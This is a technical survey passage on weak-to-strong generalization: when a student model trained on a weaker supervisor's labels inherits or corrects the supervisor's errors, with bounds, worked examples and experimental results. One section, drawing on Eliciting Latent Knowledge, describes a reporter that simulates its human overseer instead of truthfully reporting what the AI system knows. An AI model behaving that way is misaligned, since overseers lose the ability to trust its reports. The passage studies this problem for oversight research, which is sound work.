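A general result follows from the definitions that Lang and colleagues use. Among the covered inputs with true label y, let G be those the supervisor labels correctly and B those it labels wrongly. Suppose the student class contains a function h that agrees with the supervisor on every input in G and B. Let U be the inputs in G where h is robust, and suppose that U makes up more than the minimum share q of G.

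1. Since h agrees with the supervisor, it is right on all of G. U is therefore one of the sets that the theorem requires to expand.
2. Suppose an input x in U had a neighbour x′ in B. Then h(x) = y, because the supervisor labels x correctly, and h(x′) ≠ y, because it labels x′ wrongly.
3. But h is robust at x, so h(x′) = h(x). This is a contradiction, so no input in U has a neighbour in B.
4. Expansion with constant c requires the neighbours of U to include at least c times U's share of G, measured as a share of B. They include none of B, so c cannot be positive.

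With c = 0, the correction bound for a fully robust student becomes error ≤ d + α, the trivial bound that holds for any student and any supervisor. The copy h attains this bound because its disagreement is zero and its error is α.

The guarantee no longer holds if h exists in the class, even if training never produces it, because expansion is a condition on every function in the class. With α = 0.10, the theorem requires q to be below 0.6, so h only has to be robust on 60% of the correctly labelled inputs for the theorem not to apply.

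The guarantee is also limited when a student copies its supervisor imperfectly. Suppose h is right and robust on all of G and corrects a share k of the wrong labels. By the same argument, any neighbour of G in B must be a corrected input, so c is at most k. If k is 5% and α is 0.10, the simple bound guarantees a gain only when the student disagrees with its supervisor on less than 0.75% of inputs.

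In the table, horror films account for 10% of the positive reviews and war films for another 10%. All three students are robust to paraphrase.

| Student's labels for positive reviews | Disagreement d | Error | Trivial bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the supervisor's | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All positive | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Negative for horror and war films | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The second student is perfect and the third is twice as bad as its supervisor, but their disagreement is the same.

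We could define neighbours more broadly, so that a horror review and a comedy review count as neighbours if they express the same opinion. The copy would then no longer be robust, and the proof would fail. But the guarantee would cover only students that ignore genre when they judge sentiment. Pretraining might produce such a student, or developers could penalise a student for treating neighbours differently.

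Burns and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind by having the students rephrase each input and rewarding consistent answers, but found no improvement on the language datasets they tested. One possible reason is that paraphrasing an input the supervisor gets wrong rarely produces one it gets right, as in the horror example, although the experiment did not test this.

### Parts of the target that the supervisor never learned

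A supervisor's labels may also lack a pattern that the student needs to learn. In the random-feature model of Oliveira and Paquette, the student's output at any stopping time is the supervisor's output with each pattern multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. If a pattern is absent from the supervisor's output, it is also absent from the student's, so that part of the target remains in full in the student's error.

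Oliveira and Paquette show how much this matters with a target made of two patterns. A degree-2 pattern makes up nearly all of the target, and a degree-4 pattern makes up the remaining share c/d of its squared length, where d is the number of input dimensions. The supervisor has d³ neurons, enough to learn the degree-2 pattern but not the degree-4 one. Its error then has two parts of similar size. Learning the degree-2 pattern imperfectly adds about A/d, for some constant A, and missing the degree-4 pattern adds about c/d.

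A student that stops at the right time removes nearly all of the first part and none of the second, so the student's error is about c/(A + c) times its supervisor's. If the two parts are equal, the student can at best halve its supervisor's error, and a larger d does not change this limit. Both models' errors approach zero as d grows, so even a very accurate supervisor can leave its student little room to improve.

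If the degree-4 share were c/d² instead, the supervisor's error would still be of order 1/d, but the missing part would be negligible by comparison, so the student's advantage would grow with d. Oliveira and Paquette prove a general version of this condition for students that stop before they learn patterns at the limit of the supervisor's capacity. Such a student's advantage grows exactly when the part of the target it has not yet learned is negligible compared with the supervisor's error.

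Shin and colleagues found that a student can learn hard patterns its supervisor cannot use, but their students had some inputs that contained both hard and easy patterns. The patterns in the random-feature model are uncorrelated, so labels based on one give no information about another. The student also starts from zero, whereas a pretrained model may already have learned part of what its supervisor missed.

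### The square of the supervisor's error

Even when the supervisor learns every part of the target, a student that only shrinks its supervisor's patterns cannot become arbitrarily accurate. Scale the target so that its mean square is 1, and let p_j be the share of this that lies in pattern j, so that the p_j add up to 1. Let r_j be the fraction of pattern j that is missing from the supervisor's output, averaged over its random features. In Oliveira and Paquette's formulas, the supervisor's error is

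L = Σ p_j r_j.

The student's average output lacks at least the same fraction of each pattern, which contributes p_j r_j² to its squared error. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied to the lists √p_j and √p_j r_j, gives

L² = (Σ p_j r_j)² ≤ (Σ p_j)(Σ p_j r_j²) = Σ p_j r_j² ≤ student's error.

The student's error cannot fall below the square of the supervisor's error, no matter when training stops. It can equal that square only if the supervisor misses the same fraction of every pattern in the target. Suppose the supervisor misses 1% of a pattern that makes up 99% of the target, and all of a pattern that makes up the other 1%. The supervisor's error is 0.0199, whose square is about 0.0004, but the student's error is at least 0.0101.

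Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) proved the original bound in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*. Their bound applies to the networks' actual errors, not to formulas that approximate them, and its constant is slightly smaller, so the student's error is at least ¾L². They also showed that in a chain where each student supervises the next, the last student's error is at least ¼L², however long the chain is.

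Their bound assumes that the supervisor is shrinkage-optimal, meaning that nobody could reduce its error by multiplying all its outputs by a number between 0 and 1. The result for chains then has a short proof. If shrinking the supervisor g slightly does not help, E[gf] must be at least E[g²]. Hence

L = 1 − 2E[gf] + E[g²] ≤ 1 − E[g²],

so the length of g is at most √(1 − L). Each student in the chain can only shrink the patterns further, so the last one is no longer than g. The target has length 1, which puts it at a distance of at least 1 − √(1 − L) from the last student. This is at least L/2, and squaring it gives L²/4.

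The assumption excludes supervisors that fit a lot of noise. If the target is the coin flip u and the supervisor outputs u + v, its error is 1, and halving its output would reduce the error to ½. A student that learns u long before v can stop training before it learns v, with an error close to zero, far below the square of the supervisor's error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how fast errors fall as the amount of data grows. If the supervisor is optimally tuned, the student's error cannot fall at a faster rate than the supervisor's. If the supervisor is badly tuned, the student can sometimes reach the best possible rate, even when the supervisor's own error never approaches zero.

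The bound also does not apply to a pretrained student, which does not start from zero and so is not limited to shrunken versions of its supervisor's patterns. And the bound is on squared error, which can be a poor guide to classification accuracy. Suppose the supervisor outputs 0.01u + 0.0995v, and we count an answer as correct if it has the same sign as u. The second term always determines the supervisor's sign, so the supervisor is right half the time. A student that filters out v outputs 0.01u, which always has the correct sign.

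This student has hardly improved in squared error. The supervisor's error is 0.99, and the student's is exactly the square of that, about 0.98. The student needs the supervisor's numerical outputs because their signs alone contain no information about u. *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) analyses classification with labels that become no better than random guessing as the problem grows. The student still learns to classify perfectly under some conditions, but only guesses under others.

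### Limits from disagreement and calibration

For classifiers that output probabilities, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, limit the gain by how far the student departs from its supervisor. Let D be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the supervisor's probabilities and the student's, which ordinary cross-entropy training minimises. They prove that

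supervisor's error − C√D ≤ student's error ≤ supervisor's error + C√D,

where both errors are divergences from the true probabilities and C is a constant.

The constant C depends on how close to zero the models' probabilities can come. If none is below γ, the two models' log probabilities differ by at most 1/γ times the difference between their probabilities. Pinsker's inequality limits that difference to √(D/2), so C = 1/(γ√2) is large enough. With γ = 0.1 and D = 0.0001, the student can beat its supervisor by at most 0.07. With D = 0.01, the limit rises to 0.71, more than the cross-entropy of guessing between two answers, so the bound is useful only when the student copies its supervisor very closely.

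Yao and colleagues call this a paradox, because a large gain requires the student to disagree with its supervisor, and training minimises that disagreement. But a student that cannot fit its supervisor's errors still disagrees with it after perfect training, as in the misfit theorems. The bound therefore rules out a gain only for students that can copy those errors and do copy them.

Their second theorem concerns calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. For each possible answer, they take the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency of that answer among inputs given the same probability. The sum of these gaps ranges from 0 to 2. According to the theorem, the student's calibration error differs from the supervisor's by at most

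2√(1 − e^(−D)).

If the supervisor's calibration error is 0.30 and D is 0.01, the student's would have to be at least 0.10.

This bound holds if we compare both models' average probabilities with the actual frequencies over the same groups of inputs, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose "yes" is the correct answer half the time, and the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.51 when "yes" is correct and 0.49 when it is not. The supervisor always favors the correct answer but with far too little confidence, so its calibration error is 0.98. A student that always gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, even though D is only 0.0002 and the bound would require the student's calibration error to be at least 0.95. When the groups are the same for both models, a student that closely copies an overconfident supervisor will be overconfident too.

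### Does a large enough student always copy?

There is a simple argument that the gain must disappear as students grow. A larger student can represent more functions, and a large enough one can represent its supervisor's. With enough pseudolabels and unlimited training, that function fits the labels best, so the student learns it, including its mistakes.

The argument is sound for a student that has nothing to stop it from copying its supervisor's errors. Zeinalpour and Najafi call whatever does stop a student an "active bottleneck", whether it is capacity, regularization, early stopping or a shortage of pseudolabels. How close real training comes to having no bottleneck has to be measured.

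An EleutherAI blog post describes the competition between truth and copying in Bayesian terms. The labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rules of thumb than for the truth, but the student's prior favors the truth. If the supervisor is wrong on 10% of inputs, a student that predicts the truth has to treat those errors as random noise. By a rough calculation, it then needs about 0.47 more bits to encode each label than a perfect copy of the supervisor does. Even if the prior makes the truth 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as the copy, the copy becomes more probable after about 2,100 labels.

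A stronger initial belief delays this point proportionally but does not prevent it. A larger model might reach it later because it has a stronger bias toward the truth, or sooner because it has learned enough about its supervisor to predict the mistakes easily. Neural networks also may not learn as an ideal Bayesian would.

In 2023, Burns and colleagues tested the effect of student size using models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. They trained students on supervisors' labels for 22 language datasets and measured how often each student gave the same answer as its supervisor on test inputs. Students often agreed with their supervisors at a higher rate than the supervisors were correct, so they were copying some mistakes. But larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even without early stopping. As student size increased, agreement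 with the supervisor fell most on inputs where the supervisor was wrong.

Large students still copied their supervisor's errors. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, the student's true accuracy often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen every training example once. It was therefore learning the supervisor's systematic errors rather than memorising individual labels. Using true labels to stop training at the best point recovered 15 percentage points more of the performance gap on language tasks than training to the end. The gain was about 5 points on ChatGPT's reward-modelling data, which records people's preferences between answers.

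In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by including the supervisor's answer in every prompt and asking for the student's opinion. The average gap recovered fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. In their comparison of labels with equal error rates, students quickly learned the errors when the labels were wrong on the longest prompts, but accuracy often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

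These results contradict the idea that size alone leads to copying, at least for models of that period fine-tuned on limited data. They are consistent with the argument about the limit, and the result with the added sentence shows that a large model copies readily when copying is easy. Human supervisors' mistakes may also be easy to copy, as Burns and colleagues warned.

Xu and colleagues describe what a student must do, other than copy its supervisor, to gain from the labels. If many different supervisors could have led to the same student, and that student equals their average, then for squared error the term that separates gain from misfit averages to zero. The expected gain therefore equals the expected misfit, even if the student cannot represent the target. A student that copies perfectly also satisfies this condition, since only one supervisor could have produced it, but its misfit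 and gain are both zero. By this account, a larger student helps only if its training leads it to the same answer from supervisors with different accidental errors.

In 2025, Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to recognise harmless responses, then extended the training so that the students would imitate their supervisors more closely. They warn that too much optimisation can make a student rely too heavily on its supervisor's labels. According to *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a central difficulty is that directly imitating weaker models holds a strong student back and damages abilities it already has.

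Neither observation shows whether larger students still copy fewer mistakes. To find out, researchers would need to measure how often students of different sizes agree with the supervisor when it is wrong. Anthropic reports the performance gap recovered for its testbeds in chat preferences, mathematics and coding, but this metric alone does not separate accuracy lost by copying mistakes from accuracy lost by making new ones.

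### Training on something other than agreement

If copying the supervisor minimises the training loss, one remedy is to change the loss. Burns and colleagues added a term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this term raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, and in a few cases matched the correct labels more often than the supervisor's labels.

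The new term works only if the student's confident predictions tend to be right. It slightly lowered accuracy for smaller students. It also did little when the prompt contained the supervisor's answer: the average gap recovered was 0.046, compared with about 0.8 on the original tasks. The effect varied greatly between tasks, though, and some still showed a real gain.

Another option is to train on the difference between two weaker models, one good at a task and one worse at it. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* applies this difference to the strong student's own base model, and the student then learns from this adjusted version of itself. In the essay example, a length bonus that both weaker models share would cancel out, but the student could still learn a bonus that only the better model gives.

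Clean labels can also recover what a student has learned but does not show in its answers. Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned students on flawed labels, then froze them and fitted a new linear layer to true labels. On a subset of the language datasets, this averaged 78% accuracy. A linear layer fitted the same way to the original pretrained model reached 72%, and fine-tuning the whole model on true labels reached 82%. Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the student's features, even though its answers still contained some of its supervisor's mistakes.

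## What changes when the supervisor is stronger

A better supervisor can reduce the errors a student inherits, but it can also reduce the student's gain over the supervisor. If the student can represent the target, a perfect supervisor leaves it with no error and no gain. The final error matters to someone who wants an accurate student, while the gain matters to someone deciding whether to train a student when the supervisor is already available.

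### A more accurate supervisor with a worse student

In the coin-flip example, the target is u, the supervisor outputs u + az + bv, and the student copies z but has no access to v. The student's error is a² and its gain is b². The table compares six supervisors. The last column is the performance gap recovered, which here equals the gain divided by the supervisor's error because the clean-label student has zero error.

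| a | b | Supervisor's error | Student's error | Gain | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.25 | 0.25 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 80% |
| 1.5 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0 | 0% |

Replacing the first row's supervisor with the one that has a = 1.5 and b = 0 cuts the supervisor's error from 5 to 2.25 but raises the student's from 1 to 2.25. The new supervisor no longer makes the error in v, which the student would not have reproduced anyway, but it makes a larger error in z. Reducing only b, as in the second row, shrinks the student's gain and leaves its accuracy unchanged, because the student improves only when a falls.

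If the target lies in the student class, a new supervisor is certain to produce a better student than the old one when the supervisor's error is below the old *student's* error. This is because the inherited error cannot exceed the supervisor's total error, so the new student is at least as accurate as its supervisor. In the example the threshold is 1, and the error of the supervisor in the last row is below it. If the student class misses part of the target, this guarantee requires the new supervisor's error to be below the old student's error minus the clean-label student's error.

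If all of the supervisor's errors instead shrink in proportion, the inherited and filtered parts shrink by the same proportion, and the student becomes more accurate. Its gain over the supervisor still falls. If the student cannot fully represent the target, the gain eventually becomes negative, which means the supervisor is more accurate than any student it could train.

Li and Cai simulated many supervisors to see how well their accuracy predicted the accuracy of their students. The rank correlation between the two, which is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.70 when the supervisors' errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when the errors had more structure. They did not settle how much the two rankings disagree for real supervisors.

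### Fewer mistakes, but harder to correct

In classification, a stronger supervisor has a lower error rate α, but its remaining mistakes may be harder to correct. The expansion constant c measures how widely the inputs it labels correctly connect to those it labels wrongly. A fully robust student that disagrees with its supervisor as little as possible has an error of α(1 − c), as in the table on disagreement, where α = 0.10 and c = 0.8.

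Suppose a supervisor mislabels 10% of positive reviews. Scattered mistakes with correctly labelled neighbours account for 8 percentage points, and horror reviews whose neighbours are all mislabelled too account for the other 2. Then c can be at most 0.8, and we assume it reaches this value. The table shows three supervisors that each make half as many mistakes. Its last column gives the tighter correction bound for a student whose disagreement is two percentage points above the minimum.

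| Scattered mistakes | Coherent mistakes | α | c | Student's error at minimum disagreement | Bound with two more points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.8 | 0.02 | 0.044 |
| 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.032 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.041 |
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.051 |

If both kinds of mistake halve, the guarantee improves. If only the scattered mistakes decrease, the student at minimum disagreement is no better off, because it would have corrected those mistakes itself. In the last row, the supervisor makes fewer mistakes overall but a larger number of coherent ones. The guarantee is then worse than for the original supervisor, and with two more points of disagreement it no longer ensures any gain. The coherent mistakes play the same role here as the error in z in the coin-flip example.

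For students at minimum disagreement, a better supervisor improves the guarantee if α(1 − c) falls. When α halves from 0.10 to 0.05, c must stay above 0.6 for the guarantee to improve.

For inputs without labels, c matters even more. Suppose the student's disagreement is two percentage points above cα. With c = 0.8, halving α from 0.10 to 0.05 lowers the bound on the student's error only from 3.1% to 2.8%. If c also falls to 0.4, the bound rises to 5.6%.

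In their film-review experiment, Lang and colleagues measured the error rate α and the expansion constant c separately for negative and positive reviews. On negative reviews, α was 0.11 and c was 0.848, so α(1 − c) is about 0.02. On positive reviews, α was 0.33 and c was 0.497, which gives about 0.17. The lower error rate came with the higher expansion constant. But both pairs come from the same two-word rule applied to different classes, so they do not show how c changes when a supervisor improves.

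### More data or closer features

The variance formula of Dong and colleagues distinguishes two ways to improve a supervisor. Training it on more labelled examples makes it fit less noise. Giving it features closer to the student's may also do this, but the student can then copy more of the noise that remains.

The next table starts from the earlier example, which has label noise of variance 0.01, a student with 100 features, and 10,000 pseudolabels. The second supervisor has the same features as the first but trains on twice as many examples. The third trains on the original 401 examples but uses only 100 features, 90 of which the student shares.

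| Supervisor | Labelled examples | Features | Shared features | Supervisor's variance | Student's variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 401 | 200 | 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0006 |
| More data | 801 | 200 | 10 | 0.0033 | 0.0002 |
| Closer features | 401 | 100 | 90 | 0.0033 | 0.0030 |

The two improved supervisors have the same variance, but the student's variance is 15 times as large with closer features as with more data. More data reduces the variance of supervisor and student by the same factor, three in this case, because it leaves the shared fraction of the noise unchanged. Closer features also reduce the supervisor's variance by a factor of three, but they increase the student's by a factor of five.

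The table leaves out bias. Supervisor features closer to the student's may also express the target better, which would reduce the student's error from the supervisor's bias. Whether the third supervisor is a bad choice therefore depends on how much of the original supervisor's error was noise.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) extends the analysis to data in which some features predict the label only by coincidence. The gain again increases as the two models' features become less similar.

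### A larger improvement factor, but a smaller gain

In the random-feature model, a stronger supervisor is a wider one. If we scale the target to have mean square 1, the student's error is at least L², where L is the supervisor's error. This limit allows the following improvements.

| Supervisor's error | Lowest student error | Largest gain | Improvement factor | Largest gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
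| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 10 | 90% |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 100 | 99% |

A better supervisor therefore allows a larger improvement factor, 1/L, and a larger share of the gap, 1 − L. The largest possible gain, L − L², peaks at L = 0.5 and falls as the supervisor improves further, because little error remains to remove. These are upper limits. Oliveira and Paquette prove that a student's error can reach the order of L² for a target with a single pattern, but if the supervisor never learns part of the target, the improvement factor may stop growing even as L approaches zero.

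In the coin-flip example, by contrast, a better supervisor could have any effect on the improvement factor, because nothing links the two kinds of error. Halving both a and b leaves the factor at 5, and reducing b alone lowers it. In the random-feature model, the supervisor is always the best fit within its own features, and this determines how its error divides. A share L of the error comes from reproducing the target too weakly, which the student cannot correct if the shortfall is the same for every pattern in the target. The rest comes from unrelated patterns, which the student can filter out. As L falls, the student inherits a smaller share of the supervisor's error.

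A wider supervisor also makes the student's stopping time less critical. For a target of degree k₀ in d dimensions and a supervisor with d^α neurons, the student needs a training time of about d^(k₀+1) to learn the target, and it copies most of the supervisor's error only after about d^(α+1). If we multiply the supervisor's width by d, the time to learn the target stays the same, but the time to copy the error becomes d times as long.

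### What the performance gap recovered leaves out

Theorists still use the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the student's improvement over its supervisor divided by the improvement that a student trained on clean labels makes over the same supervisor. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), for example, counts any case where the student's error is below its supervisor's as weak-to-strong generalization, and uses PGR to measure how good the result is.

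PGR alone is not enough to choose a supervisor. In the coin-flip table, the supervisor with a = 1 and b = 2 gives a PGR of 80% and a student error of 1. The supervisor with a = 0.9 and b = 0 gives a PGR of zero but a lower student error.

PGR also becomes unreliable when the supervisor is nearly as accurate as the clean-label student. If their accuracies differ by 20 percentage points, a one-point error in measuring the accuracy of the student trained on the supervisor's labels changes PGR by 5 percentage points. If they differ by 2 points, the same error changes PGR by 50 points.

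If the supervisor is more accurate than the clean-label student, the PGR can be positive even when the student trained on the supervisor's labels is less accurate than the supervisor. Suppose the target is u + v and the supervisor outputs u + 0.5z + 1.5v. The supervisor's error is 0.5, the clean-label student's is 1, and the student trained on the supervisor's labels has the largest error, 1.25. That student's PGR is (0.5 − 1.25)/(0.5 − 1), or 150%.

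Dong and colleagues found a less extreme version of this conflict. They prove a lower bound on PGR that falls as the supervisor trains on more examples, unless both models' features express the target almost perfectly. More examples reduce the supervisor's noise, which the student is good at filtering, but they don't reduce the errors caused by the supervisor's features.

For example, suppose the best possible fit to the target has an error of 0.0003 with the original supervisor's features and 0.0001 with the student's.

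| Supervisor's labelled examples | Lower bound on PGR | Upper bound on the student's error |
|---|---|---|
| 401 | 87% | 0.0013 |
| 801 | 79% | 0.0007 |
| 2,201 | 51% | 0.0005 |

The student's guaranteed accuracy improves in every row, while the guaranteed PGR falls. The measured PGR also fell in the simulations and in an experiment on estimating people's ages from photographs. Adding random noise to the true ages used for training raised PGR, so a developer could improve this score by making the supervisor worse.

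### Experiments with supervisors of different sizes

In 2023, Burns and colleagues varied the size of both the supervisor and the student within the GPT-4 family. Almost every student beat its supervisor, but the effect of a larger supervisor depended on the task.

- On the language datasets, PGR rose with the size of the supervisor and of the student. It was above 20% even for very weak supervisors and often above 50% for the largest students.
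- On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero for the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. For a given supervisor, larger students recovered less of the gap.
- On ChatGPT's reward-modelling data, PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%, even when the two models were close in size.

We can work out from these results how final accuracy changed, because the student's accuracy equals the supervisor's plus PGR times the gap. If a larger supervisor is more accurate and gives a higher PGR, the same student must be more accurate too. Its gain over the supervisor could still rise or fall. For example, if the clean-label student scores 90%, a supervisor with 60% accuracy and a PGR of 20% produces a student with 66%, a gain of 6 points. A supervisor with 80% accuracy and a PGR of 50% produces a student with 85%, a gain of 5 points.

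The experiments suggest that stronger supervisors usually produced better students on language and chess tasks. This doesn't contradict the coin-flip example, in which the more accurate supervisor made a larger error in the feature that the student could copy. Models from one family with similar pretraining may improve more evenly. When Xue and colleagues used supervisors from different families, a supervisor's size was sometimes a poor guide to its student's error.

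Burns and colleagues also tried bootstrapping, which means building up to a strong supervisor in steps. A small model trained a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, and so on for three rounds. On chess puzzles, this improved the final student, especially when it was large. In preliminary tests, it helped only slightly on the language datasets and not at all on reward modelling. Their explanation is that chess was the only setting where PGR fell as the gap between the two models widened.

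Coin flips can show when an intermediate model helps. A supervisor that outputs u + z + 2v teaches our usual student u + z. If a model placed between them can represent u and v but not z, it learns u + 2v, and the final student then learns u from it and makes no error. An intermediate model that can represent z would pass the error on. The intermediate model helps by removing an error that the final student cannot filter out itself, and a larger model of the same kind may not remove it.

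### When a better teacher gives a worse student

In knowledge distillation, a large model, the teacher, usually supervises a smaller one, the student. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) varied the teacher's quality over a wide range. They trained student language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, some larger than their teachers. The students had no pretraining and learned only from their teachers' probabilities for the next token, a word or part of a word.

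As the teacher improved, the student improved at first but eventually became worse, a pattern researchers call the capacity gap. In every case, the student diverged more from a better teacher. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the gap to differences in what the two models can represent and how well they can learn, with size as only one factor. For a fixed amount of training data, a larger student therefore does best with a better teacher than a smaller student does.

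The scaling law from Busbridge and colleagues predicts the student's cross-entropy to within about 1%. It adds the teacher's cross-entropy to a term for how closely the student can imitate the teacher. As the student's size and training data grow without limit, this term goes to zero and the student matches its teacher. The term is never negative, so the formula does not cover the runs in which they observed a student beating its teacher.

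In the theory of linear students, a capacity gap can arise only if the student doesn't fit its labels as closely as its class allows. With squared error, a student that fits them that closely does at least as well with a perfect supervisor as with any other. The learner that halves every label shows how a gap can arise. If the target is 1, a perfect supervisor produces a student that outputs ½, with a squared error of ¼. A supervisor that outputs 2 has a squared error of 1, but its student outputs exactly 1. Li and Cai's exact risk formula allows for this, because a supervisor's errors can cancel the student's tendency to shrink its answers. This doesn't establish that the gap in language models has a similar cause.

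Busbridge and colleagues found that two teachers with the same cross-entropy had the same effect on the student, even if one was larger and the other had trained on more data. This seems to conflict with the idea that the pattern of errors matters. But all the teachers had the same kind of architecture and trained on the same collection of English web text, so their errors may have followed much the same pattern at any given loss. That would leave accuracy as the only relevant difference between them.

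The study also compares distillation with ordinary training on real text. With enough data or computation, a student of a given size did at least as well without a teacher. If a teacher would have to be trained for only one student, the computation is better used to train the student directly. Distillation is more efficient when a teacher already exists or can serve many students, provided the student's training budget is not too large.

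### Making the overseer too costly to simulate

*Eliciting latent knowledge* considers another reason to strengthen a supervisor. A reporter trained to state what an AI system knows might instead simulate its human overseer. One proposal is to improve the overseer, for example with help from other AI systems, until simulating it takes more computation than translating the system's knowledge directly. Training that penalizes computation would then favour the honest reporter.

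The misfit and inheritance bounds depend on whether the student can represent the supervisor's error, which may be much simpler than the supervisor, and they contain no term for computation. Suppose a panel of experts debates each essay for hours but still adds a point to its score for every hundred words. Simulating the debate would take a lot of computation, but a student that can judge essays well only needs to add a multiple of the length to reproduce the panel's scores.

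An error that is too complex to copy exactly may still have a simple part. Suppose the error has a mean square of 1 and is the sum of 0.5z and a pattern that the student cannot represent. The student still learns 0.5z, and so inherits a quarter of the error's mean square.

If the student lacks the capacity to imitate its supervisor, the error lies outside the student class and the bounds do predict a gain. A LessWrong post on weak-to-strong generalization argues that a student must be much stronger than its supervisor before we can be sure it will imitate the supervisor. The post compares this to video-game emulators, which need far more powerful hardware than the original consoles. The argument is less reassuring about very capable systems, which may be strong enough to imitate their supervisors.

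Of the bottlenecks that Zeinalpour and Najafi list, cost can also enter through regularization and early stopping.

Regularization matches the proposal most closely. Suppose the supervisor outputs u + z, where u is the truth and z is the supervisor's error, and the student pays a penalty of λ times the square of its coefficient on z. Least-squares training then gives z a coefficient of 1/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, the student's error falls from 1 to 0.01, and adding pseudolabels does not change this as long as the penalty keeps its weight relative to the average training error. But if the penalty applies to u instead, the student outputs 0.1u + z and its error rises to 1.81. The proposal therefore works only if the supervisor's errors take more computation than the truth does. For questions that are hard even for a very capable system, the truth may take more computation than the errors.

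With early stopping, the student's error depends on how slowly it learns the supervisor's errors. In the earlier example, the supervisor output 0.9u + 0.3w, where w was a pattern the student learned at speed 0.01, and the student's error after a training time of 100 was 0.046. If w were ten times slower to learn, the error at that time would be 0.011. Training for ten times as long would bring the error back to 0.046, so slower learning delays the copying without preventing it. This applies to the proposal only if errors that take a lot of computation are also slow to learn, which does not follow from the random-feature model.

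A stronger supervisor may help in a simpler way, by making fewer mistakes. In the EleutherAI calculation, a student that predicts the truth needs about 0.47 extra bits per label when the supervisor is wrong on 10% of inputs, 0.08 when it is wrong on 1%, and about 0.011 when it is wrong on 0.1%. A student whose prior makes the truth 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times as probable as a copy of the supervisor would therefore favour the truth for about 2,100 labels at the 10% error rate, 12,400 at 1%, and 88,000 at 0.1%. This delay does not depend on how hard the supervisor is to simulate.

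## Averaging several supervisors

A developer with several supervisors can train the student on the average of their outputs. Averaging cancels errors that differ between supervisors but keeps the errors they share. The labels usually become more accurate, but the student improves only if averaging cancels errors the student would otherwise have copied.

### What averaging does to squared error

Let g₁ to g_k be the supervisors, ḡ their average and f the target. At any input, each supervisor's error is its distance from the average plus the average's own error:

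g_j − f = (g_j − ḡ) + (ḡ − f).

If we square both sides and take the mean over the k supervisors, the cross term disappears because the distances g_j − ḡ add up to zero. Taking the mean over inputs as well gives

error of the average = mean error of the supervisors − spread,

where the spread is the supervisors' mean squared distance from their average.

The spread is never negative, so the average is at least as accurate as a typical supervisor, though it can be worse than the best one. If the target is the coin flip u and the supervisors output u and u + 2v, their average is u + v, which has an error of 1, while the first supervisor makes no error. A developer can estimate the spread from unlabelled inputs but needs true labels to estimate the mean error. A large spread could therefore mean that averaging produces good labels or just that some supervisors are bad.

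If the supervisors are equally good, the result depends on how closely their errors are related. Suppose each error has mean zero and variance σ² over inputs, and any two errors have correlation ρ. Then the error of the average has variance

(1/k²) [kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding supervisors shrinks only the second term, so the variance never falls below ρσ², the variance from the error they share. With σ² = 1, the variance is as follows:

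| Correlation ρ | 1 supervisor | 3 supervisors | 9 supervisors | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.5, adding two supervisors to the first removes a third of the error, and adding more never brings the total removed above half.

### Errors the student would have copied

Label accuracy affects the student only through the errors the student inherits. Our usual student can represent u and z but not v, and the target is u. The table compares two pairs of supervisors, each with an error of 5.

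| Supervisors | Correlation of their errors | Error of their average | Student of either supervisor | Student of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u + z + 2v and u + z − 2v | −0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| u + z + 2v and u − z + 2v | 0.6 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The variance formula gives an error of 5(−0.6 + 1.6/2) = 1 for the first pair's average and 5(0.6 + 0.4/2) = 4 for the second's, so the first pair's averaged labels are much more accurate. But the supervisors in the first pair disagree only about v, which the student ignores, so averaging them leaves the student's error at 1. Those in the second pair disagree about z, which the student copies, so averaging them lowers the student's error to 0.

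A linear student makes this easy to state in general. Li and Cai point out that training such a student on an average of labels gives the same result as training one student per supervisor and averaging the students. The identity for supervisors therefore holds for students too:

error of the student trained on the average = mean error of the separate students − spread of the separate students.

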